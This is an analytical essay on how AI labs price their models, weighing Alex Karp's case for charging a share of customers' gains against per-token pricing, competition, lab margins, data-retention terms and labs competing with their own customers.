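One of Karp's arguments rests on how the labs charge, not on what his customers told him. If he could make someone $1 billion tomorrow, he said on *Squawk Box*, he would offer to do it for 30 per cent. "Why are they charging for tokens if it's so valuable?" he asked in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'*. Palantir had posted the day before that token sellers "refuse to charge based on value", which The Next Web read as aimed directly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

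The argument is stronger than it first sounds, because a seller usually knows more about its product than the buyer does, and a confident seller can wait to be paid until the product has worked. Suppose a lab could sell $10 million of tokens for a project that might earn the customer $1 billion. A 30 per cent share of the gains would instead bring in $300 million if the project succeeded. The lab's computing costs would be the same either way, so on average it would earn more from the share if the chance of success were above one in thirty. If the lab insists on the $10 million, the customer might reasonably suspect that it thinks the chance is lower than that.

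That suspicion is only reasonable if the customer would have agreed to hand over the 30 per cent. Usually it has a cheaper option.

### What a rival does to the price

Suppose a task uses $10 of tokens and saves the customer $200. The lab asks for 30 per cent of the saving, or $60. A rival with an equally good model for the task can cover its costs at $10 and offers to do it for that price. The customer would keep $190 with the rival and $140 with the first lab, so the first lab has to cut its price to about $10 or lose the work. The price would still be about $10 if the task saved $2,000, because it depends on what the rival will accept, not on what the customer gains.

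Electricity is valuable to a hospital's surgeons even though it is sold by the kilowatt-hour. The hospital pays the same rate to run an operating theatre as to light the car park. A supplier that demanded a share of the hospital's income would lose the contract to one that charged for the amount used.

If one lab charged a share of the gains while its rivals kept selling tokens, customers would also bring it their least valuable tasks and the ones most likely to fail, and buy tokens elsewhere for the rest. For example, if a task used $10 of tokens, a customer would pay less under a 30 per cent share only if the task was worth less than about $33. The lab could therefore lose money even if its model were excellent.

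Token prices respond to competition. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for low-cost work, in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80 per cent on 30 July (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The cut did not change how useful Luna was. Woolf reads OpenAI's own chart as showing that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at the old price. Earlier in July, Meta had begun selling access to its new model at roughly a quarter of the advertised price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Siegler.

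Competition is weaker at the top of the market. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that the price of any level of capability keeps falling, but argues that labs can still make money by staying ahead. While only one model can do a job, its owner could charge far more than the job costs to run, perhaps even a share of the gains. Raising the price per token would be much simpler, though.

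### Agreeing on the gain

In Karp's example, nobody disputes where the $1 billion came from, but real gains are harder to attribute. Suppose a company's profit rises from $10 million to $12 million in the year after it adopts a lab's model. The lab claims 30 per cent of the increase, or $600,000. The customer replies that profit would have reached $11 million anyway, which halves the claim to $300,000. It also says its own staff deserve half the credit for the remaining gain because they reorganised the work around the model, so it offers $150,000. Both sides could be sincere, but they can't settle the dispute without a baseline.

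According to Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing*, a lab and its customer would first have to define success together, connect their tracking systems and agree on who gets the credit, with the finance and legal departments involved. The lab would also need to see the customer's results in some detail. Karp himself says these customers already think the labs learn too much about their businesses, so many would presumably refuse.

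When people use a model for general tasks, it may not even be clear whether there was a gain. Valiopt gives the example of a user asking a model to build a website. The request could use a million tokens or a billion, and the seller still might not know whether the user got what they wanted.

Sharing gains would also remove the customer's reason to economise on tokens. If the customer pays only out of its gains, an extra run of the agent costs it nothing, and tokenmaxxing continues at the lab's expense. The lab would soon have to limit usage.

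### Who pays for failed work

Charging by the token is therefore very weak evidence about whether tokens are valuable. But it puts the risk of useless output on the buyer, and Karp has a point there. The lab also gets paid more when an agent takes unnecessary steps than when it finishes quickly. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* describes an extreme case, in which a developer ran a hundred agents in parallel and used $1.3 million of OpenAI tokens in thirty days.

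A lab that wastes its customers' tokens risks losing those customers to a more efficient rival, which limits how much it can profit from inflating token use. But this limit applies only if customers notice the waste, and many don't measure it.

Paying for results doesn't by itself make the work cheaper. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, a seller paid only for successes must charge *c*/*q* for each one to break even, which is what the customer would pay on average for each success by buying the tokens.

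The arrangement helps when the seller knows more about *q* than the buyer does. If each attempt costs $10, a customer who thinks half of them will fail expects to pay $20 per success. A seller who knows that 80 per cent will succeed can profitably charge anything above $12.50 per success. A seller whose true rate is 40 per cent needs $25 to break even, so it can't match that offer. A seller's willingness to be paid by results is therefore evidence of confidence, as Karp assumes, but he is wrong to treat the lack of such an offer as equally good evidence of doubt.

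### Paying for resolved cases

Customer service is where outcome-based pricing, or charging for a result instead of for usage, has gone furthest, since both sides can more or less agree on what a result is. TNW gives these terms:

| Seller | What the customer pays for | Price | Charge if the AI fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | Resolved conversation | $0.99 | No |
| Zendesk | Verified resolution | About $1.20–$1.50 on committed volume | No |
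| Salesforce, at launch | Conversation of up to 24 hours | $2 | Yes |
| Salesforce, Flex Credits | Individual action | About $0.10 | Yes |

Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, a loss of 22 cents. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, says that Fin later reached the profit margins of ordinary software. In Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026), Intercom says that charging for resolutions forced it to improve the product faster. Intercom has an interest in defending this pricing model, but the incentive to improve is real, because every failed conversation costs it money and earns nothing.

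Even a support case can be hard to judge, because a customer who closes the chat may have got an answer or given up. Since May, Zendesk has billed only for cases that a language model confirms as resolved within 72 hours of the conversation. It no longer charges for "contained" cases, the industry's term for conversations that never reach a human. This protects buyers from paying for customers who gave up, but it relies on one language model to assess another's work, so a buyer with a large bill would be wise to check a sample by hand.

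Salesforce's customers found its $2 charge expensive and impossible to forecast. Salesforce responded with Flex Credits, which measure usage in smaller units but still charge for failed actions. More recently, Salesforce has begun trying to charge only when the AI works, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

Sierra also sells customer-service agents and charges by outcome. Its co-founder, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI's board. In Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents* (2026), recorded months before Karp's interview, he called outcome-based pricing the future of the software business. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models* that start-ups can adopt it more easily than established companies.

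None of these fees is the 30 per cent that Karp described. Fin costs $0.99 whether it saves a $20 order or a customer worth $2 million, so the buyer keeps nearly all the gain from a valuable case. Rogo, a start-up that sells AI to investment banks, may come closer to this. *AI Is changing the price of work* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Rogo charges per user but is exploring a cut of the revenue from mergers and share sales that it helps banks to win. Banks record a fee for each deal, so the revenue to be shared is known, but Rogo would still have to show how much it contributed.

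Hoffman's precedent is Rolls-Royce, which in the 1960s began charging airlines for the hours an engine ran. Rolls-Royce then had to pay for maintenance, and planes became more reliable, even though the company took no percentage of the airlines' ticket sales.

Outcome-based pricing is spreading, but from a low base. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23 per cent of companies building AI products used it, up from 18 per cent six months earlier. TNW reports that in May the research firm Futurum found 43 per cent of buyers preferred to pay for consumption and 27 per cent for outcomes. If customers were as sure as Karp suggests that tokens create no value, far more of them should want to pay only for results.

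### What OpenAI and Anthropic have tried

Almost six months before Karp asked why OpenAI didn't share in its customers' gains, the company had announced that it intended to. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), expected AI to move into areas such as drug discovery, energy and financial modelling. There, she wrote, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created."

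Hospitality Today's *OpenAI plans to take a cut of customers' AI-aided discoveries* describes the plan as an early idea for cases where OpenAI's model materially contributes to a profitable result. OpenAI had not settled how to attribute the profit or enforce its claim. The plan is close to what Karp says a confident seller would do. But it might make his customers angrier, since a lab with a claim on their discoveries would own part of the know-how they want to keep.

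Three weeks after Karp's interview, Taylor predicted that corporate IT teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months, according to *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (Chang, 2026). In August, The Information reported that OpenAI had, "in recent months", started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a support request. OpenAI hasn't announced the scheme or published its terms. Valiopt doubts that the scheme marks a change in how the labs price their models generally, and OpenAI's later statements support that view. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published in September, Friar (2026) still describes a business built on advertising, subscriptions and usage, though she writes that what matters to customers is "the completed task".

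Anthropic is trying to charge for results through a separate company. In May it formed a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs to provide AI services to businesses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*). By November the venture, now called Ode, was pushing for payment by results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. A firm that builds one tool for one client can agree on a target before it starts, which Anthropic can't do with everyone who sends its models a request.

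Palantir's word "refuse" was therefore too strong for OpenAI, which had said publicly that it wanted to charge a share of the gains. The word fits ordinary customers' contracts better, since most of them still don't offer that option.

### How Palantir charges

Karp says Palantir already does what he asks of the labs. In TBPN's *Alex Karp on why Palantir's value-based model is winning* (2025), an interview summary, he says Palantir sets its price after it has created value and takes a minority share of that value. He contrasts this with older software companies, whose customers, he says, pay because they can't leave.

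The public evidence is less clear. Under its standard terms for AIP, Palantir meters computing, as the labs meter tokens. Its best-known British contract, which NHS England awarded in 2023 to a consortium that Palantir leads, is worth up to £330 million, according to International Policy Digest. Payments under that ceiling might depend on results, but the ceiling itself is a fixed sum, not a percentage of what the health service saves. "Value-based" can also mean that the seller negotiates a fee based on the customer's estimated gain and collects it even if the gain never comes. Only the contracts could show how often Palantir's fee depends on the customer actually gaining.

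Even if Karp's description is accurate, it doesn't show that Palantir's software creates more value than tokens do. A seller can charge by value when its customers have no close substitute. A company can often move work from Claude to GPT without much trouble, but International Policy Digest questions whether the NHS could leave Palantir's platform without severe disruption. If the NHS can't, Palantir is in a much better position than an AI lab to ask for a share of the gains.

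### Do customers pay the true cost?

Karp also said the labs lose money because "the client refuses to pay the true cost." In his view, only the application layer and computing make real profits. *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg made the opposite complaint about a week later, telling Bloomberg that some labs' prices had "very high margins". Meta's low price doesn't prove Zuckerberg right, because Meta appeared willing to spend a fortune subsidising it, according to The Information.

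Both men can be partly right because they count different costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so it excludes the cost of training the next model. SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 65 per cent overall and above 80 per cent on metered use, according to *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In 2024 the margin was minus 94 per cent, which means Anthropic spent $194 serving customers for every $100 they paid.

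Barclays made similar estimates for the whole industry in August, as 高 reports in *AI利润格局*. The bank put the labs' margin on running models for paying customers at 50 to 65 per cent or more, up from the teens in 2025, and their training costs at about 48 per cent of revenue.

| For each $100 of revenue | At a 50% margin | At a 65% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Left after serving paying customers | $50 | $65 |
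| Training | −$48 | −$48 |
| Left for salaries, free users and everything else | $2 | $17 |

Zuckerberg's complaint fits the first row. Karp's fits the last, where a lab can easily end up with a loss.

Anthropic's shortfall, at least, had become small by 2026. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion for the first nine months. Customers therefore covered about 96 per cent of its costs, including training, and prices 4 per cent higher would have covered the rest if nobody had bought less. The shortfall was smaller than the third-quarter donation charge.

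Anthropic's net loss for the same period was $104 billion, but most of that had nothing to do with the price of tokens, so it doesn't support Karp's claim. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing, which grew more costly on paper as Anthropic's valuation rose.

The margin estimates are less certain than the accounts. Sacra warns that its ratio of Anthropic's revenue to computing costs doesn't establish a gross margin, because those costs include more than the cost of serving customers. The ratio is consistent with a margin of 65 per cent but doesn't confirm it.

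Karp's explanation fits the recent past better. As late as April, Tangermann (2026) argued in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that AI companies were still taking heavy losses to supply tokens. One example was Anthropic's decision to stop subscribers from running OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, on flat-rate plans that weren't priced for it. Subscriptions still earn lower margins than metered use. Barclays compared two hypothetical labs and estimated an adjusted gross margin of 38 per cent for the one relying mainly on subscriptions and 55 per cent for the one relying mainly on metered use.

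But business customers have generally not refused to pay more. In May, *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* (Bratton and Holmes, 2026) described customers accepting higher costs, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing afterwards. Customers who do refuse may do so because a rival charges less, which doesn't mean they get no value from the tokens.

High margins complicate the electricity comparison. If Anthropic keeps 80 per cent of what it charges for metered use, the $10 task costs it $2 to run, so competition hasn't pushed the price down to the running cost. Part of the other $8 pays for training, a cost that any rival with its own frontier model also has to recover. Ross Sandler, the Barclays analyst, expects margins to fall as competition grows and more computing becomes available. Until they do, Zuckerberg has some reason to call the price high, but a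 customer who saves $200 on the task still keeps $190 after paying the $10.

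## Could the loss of know-how cancel the gains?

A customer that keeps $190 of a $200 saving comes out ahead unless using the model also makes it lose something worth more than $190. Karp allows for this by subtracting what a company loses from what it makes and counting the company's alpha among the possible losses.

A small loss would be enough to cancel the gains. The company in the earlier example, with an operating profit of $1 billion, spent $9 million on tokens and saved $18 million, a net gain of $9 million. If using the model also helped a competitor take 0.9 per cent of the company's profit, that gain would be gone. But the loss counts against the tokens only if the company could have avoided it by not buying them.

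In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'*, Karp says customers should be able to ask a lab two questions: "Are you keeping the data? Are you going to enter our business?" They need separate answers because a lab can enter a customer's market without having kept any of the customer's data.

### What the labs may do with customers' data

Both labs promise not to train on business customers' data without permission. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content" under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and that content includes both the customer's inputs and the model's outputs. The customer owns the outputs, and Anthropic must treat all of this content as confidential. OpenAI has had a similar rule since March 2023 for data that customers' software sends to its models, and it makes the same promise for ChatGPT's business plans.

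Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a company can let Anthropic train on its data by joining the Development Partner Program. Anthropic can also use any feedback a customer offers about the service.

A company can promise not to train on data and still keep it, and the rules on keeping it are more complicated. The table combines OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November 2026.

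| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on business data | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in |
| Standard retention | Up to 30 days, in logs used to detect abuse | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; the customer's existing settings for others |
| Zero retention | Approved customers, but not for every feature | Eligible customers on other models and, for a limited time, on Fable |
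| Reasons to keep data longer | Legal duty; protecting the service or others from harm | Legal duty; safety investigations |

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model after telling the customer in writing. Karp asked where customers' data is cached. OpenAI says it may hold an encrypted form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model.

Karp's accusation that the labs steal a business's weights is harder to make sense of. A company that rents Claude or GPT has no weights of its own to steal. OpenAI says that only the customer who pays for a custom model can use it. The accusation makes sense only if a lab secretly trains its general models on the data customers send it.

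No public case shows OpenAI or Anthropic doing that to a business customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission". The documented disputes are about storage. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Fable 5, even for customers whose contracts had promised zero retention. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the stored conversations by default, and a log records each time an approved reviewer reads one.

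DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reports in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* that many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on those terms. The ARC Prize Foundation also refused, because it didn't want to expose the secret questions it uses to test models. DeepLearning.AI adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI made a selling point of the difference. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* that OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping businesses' data. Anthropic has since offered customers a system that stores the logs in their own cloud accounts.

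Stored data can also end up with people whom neither the lab nor the customer chose. DeepLearning.AI also reports that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made OpenAI keep chat records it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect zero-retention customers, because it had none of their data to keep.

The lack of a proven breach is only partly reassuring, because customers can't see what goes into a lab's training data. DeepLearning.AI notes that neither lab has published an independent audit of its new storage system. Anthropic's terms also send unresolved disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so the public might not hear of a breach. The contract wouldn't make up for the loss of a company's alpha either. Anthropic excludes lost profits from damages and generally limits other damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months,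 or $9 million for the company above.

Still, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep its promise, because the large customers it depends on can leave at any time under the standard terms. Neither Karp nor anyone else has published evidence for his accusation of theft.

### When the supplier becomes a competitor

David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic enters its customers' markets doesn't depend on any misuse of data, because Anthropic doesn't have to read anyone's contracts to know that lawyers will pay for help with them. In a post quoted in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*, Sacks listed the products Claude Science, Claude Security, Claude Legal and Claude Code.

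Some of Anthropic's products compete with those of its customers. Above the Law (2026) explains that legal start-ups had for years taken a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, added legal instructions and safeguards, and charged a subscription, assuming that the labs would be content to sell them tokens. In February 2026 Anthropic released its own legal tools, and its *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) announced more in October. In design software, BetaKit's *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (2026) says that Figma, which had worked with Anthropic on AI tools, was reportedly blindsided when Anthropic launched Claude Design.

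Sacks's claim that Anthropic picks its markets by watching where its customers succeed is less certain. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud let it see how much they used the service, but not what they sent. If a legal software company's use grew tenfold, Anthropic could guess from that alone that the company's product was selling. But it could learn as much from the news, and coding, law and science are obvious markets for a language model. Sacks inferred the method from Anthropic's list of products. BetaKit adds that Sacks and Karp both have interests in Anthropic's competitors.

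Anthropic's contract bars customers from using its services to build a competing product, but Anthropic makes no matching promise to stay out of their markets. In Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Jiang says that Anthropic tries to treat its own developers and outside ones equally when deciding what its platform should offer. That might make competition fairer, but Anthropic could still compete with its customers.

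### What happened to Spellbook

Spellbook, which makes contract software, is the closest documented match to Karp's accounting. The tokens it bought were clearly useful. Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, an undated case study, describes Spellbook as having 5,000 customers and running mostly on Claude models. In it, Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, says an agreement that once took a lawyer about ten hours now takes about one. Anthropic then entered the contract review market. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI.

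Spellbook says zero data retention applies across its product. If that worked as described, Anthropic became a competitor without keeping any of the contracts that Spellbook processed. Spellbook's engineers also write their software with Claude Code, so some of the company's own know-how passes through Anthropic's models, though nothing suggests that Anthropic used it.

Switching to another supplier doesn't show that a company has lost business. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that Spellbook's weekly demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 in December to 450 after the news about Claude's legal tools, apparently because the publicity made lawyers curious. Those demonstrations may not lead to sales, and the competition may hurt Spellbook later. Price could also have contributed to the switch, since The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise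 Spending* describes OpenAI as more flexible about discounts. Finance software looks similar so far, since a headline in The Information reports rising revenue at two AI start-ups, Rogo and Hebbia, despite a threat from Claude.

Spellbook also probably would not have been better off without the tokens. Stevenson says nobody could have built the product before large language models, so without them there would have been much less for Anthropic to compete with.

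Companies like Spellbook could still lose as a group. Suppose 100 of them each earn $2 million a year from products built on one lab's model. Their combined success draws the lab into the market, where its competing product costs each of them $3 million a year, leaving each $1 million a year worse off. A single company that had refused to buy tokens would have given up the $2 million and still faced the lab's product, leaving it $3 million a year worse off. All of the companies would be better off if none had bought tokens, so Karp's accounting is correct for the industry, but any one company would be wrong to refuse tokens because of it.

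### Nadella's warning

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has a related worry that applies even if the labs do nothing wrong. "If you're just a consumer of a foundation model," he said at Stanford in July, "then I'm not sure how you can retain enterprise value". He wants companies to keep what they learn from using AI.

For example, an insurer's staff might correct a model's claim assessments 10,000 times a year. If the insurer saves those corrections, it can use them to test the next model or train one of its own. If it leaves them in old chats, a competitor that buys the same model starts with almost no disadvantage. Vellante uses "data communism" for the extreme case, in which every company has access to the same intelligence.

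Microsoft has its own reasons to say this. It has invested heavily in OpenAI, sells software that AI threatens, and competes with Anthropic while also selling Claude through its cloud. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft was trying to make its staff less dependent on outside AI.

The warning is reasonable, but a company can act on it without owning a model. Spellbook tried training its own model early on and gave up. It records which of the model's suggestions lawyers accept, and Stevenson says most of the value Spellbook adds is in the software around the models. This is probably one reason it could move so much of its spending to another lab.

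Karp's remedy is a model whose weights the customer controls. This protects against a lab that misuses data and gives the customer somewhere to put what it has learned, but it does not stop Anthropic from selling a competing product. Karp also conceded on air that a closed frontier model could be just as safe for a company's alpha, provided the lab answered his questions properly.

### Banks, manufacturers and hospitals

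Most large buyers of tokens don't sell software, and for them the evidence is much thinner. The nearest case is in medicine. When Anthropic announced a science product, it named the drug makers Sanofi and Novo Nordisk as customers and said it would soon start developing drugs itself. Karp responded on CNBC that businesses should ask whether they were giving up their data as well as paying for tokens. But Anthropic's plan is not yet a loss for either company. A new drug takes years of trials, and Sacra notes that Anthropic has not disclosed any significant revenue from scientific research.

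Banks have worried mainly about who holds their data, and Anthropic changed its product in response. It designed its customer-held logs with more than 100 companies, and says it spoke to every American bank that regulators class as globally important. One of the groups involved represents the security chiefs of banks such as Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. Their concerns were about regulation, audits and who may see confidential records. No bank has publicly said that a competitor gained its know-how through a model.

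No manufacturer or hospital is publicly known to have lost its competitive advantage this way either. They would be much harder for a lab to replace than a contract tool, because the lab would also need factories, surgeons or a licence. Their know-how could still reach existing competitors through a model trained on their data, but nobody has produced evidence that this has happened.

Nobody has put a figure on the loss of know-how. The largest number in circulation is the $300 billion "legal tech crash" that the Beverly Hills Bar Association (BHBA) wrote about after Anthropic released its legal tools. That was a fall in the market value of companies including Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and the owner of LexisNexis, and it reflects what investors expected those companies to earn. Crutchfield (2026), in *Why the Market Overreacted to Claude's Legal Skills Announcement*, notes that technology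 shares were falling generally and argues that investors misjudged the threat. Even if investors were right, they were pricing in a new competitor, which these companies would have faced whether or not they had bought tokens.

Even without a measured loss, a company can work out how big the risk would have to be to cancel its gain. If the company with the $9 million gain would lose $300 million by losing its know-how, the gain exceeds the expected loss as long as the risk is below 3 per cent a year. A hospital that patients choose because it is nearby has little to lose this way. A start-up that sells a single feature built on Claude could lose nearly everything, and should probably assume that Anthropic will build the same feature.
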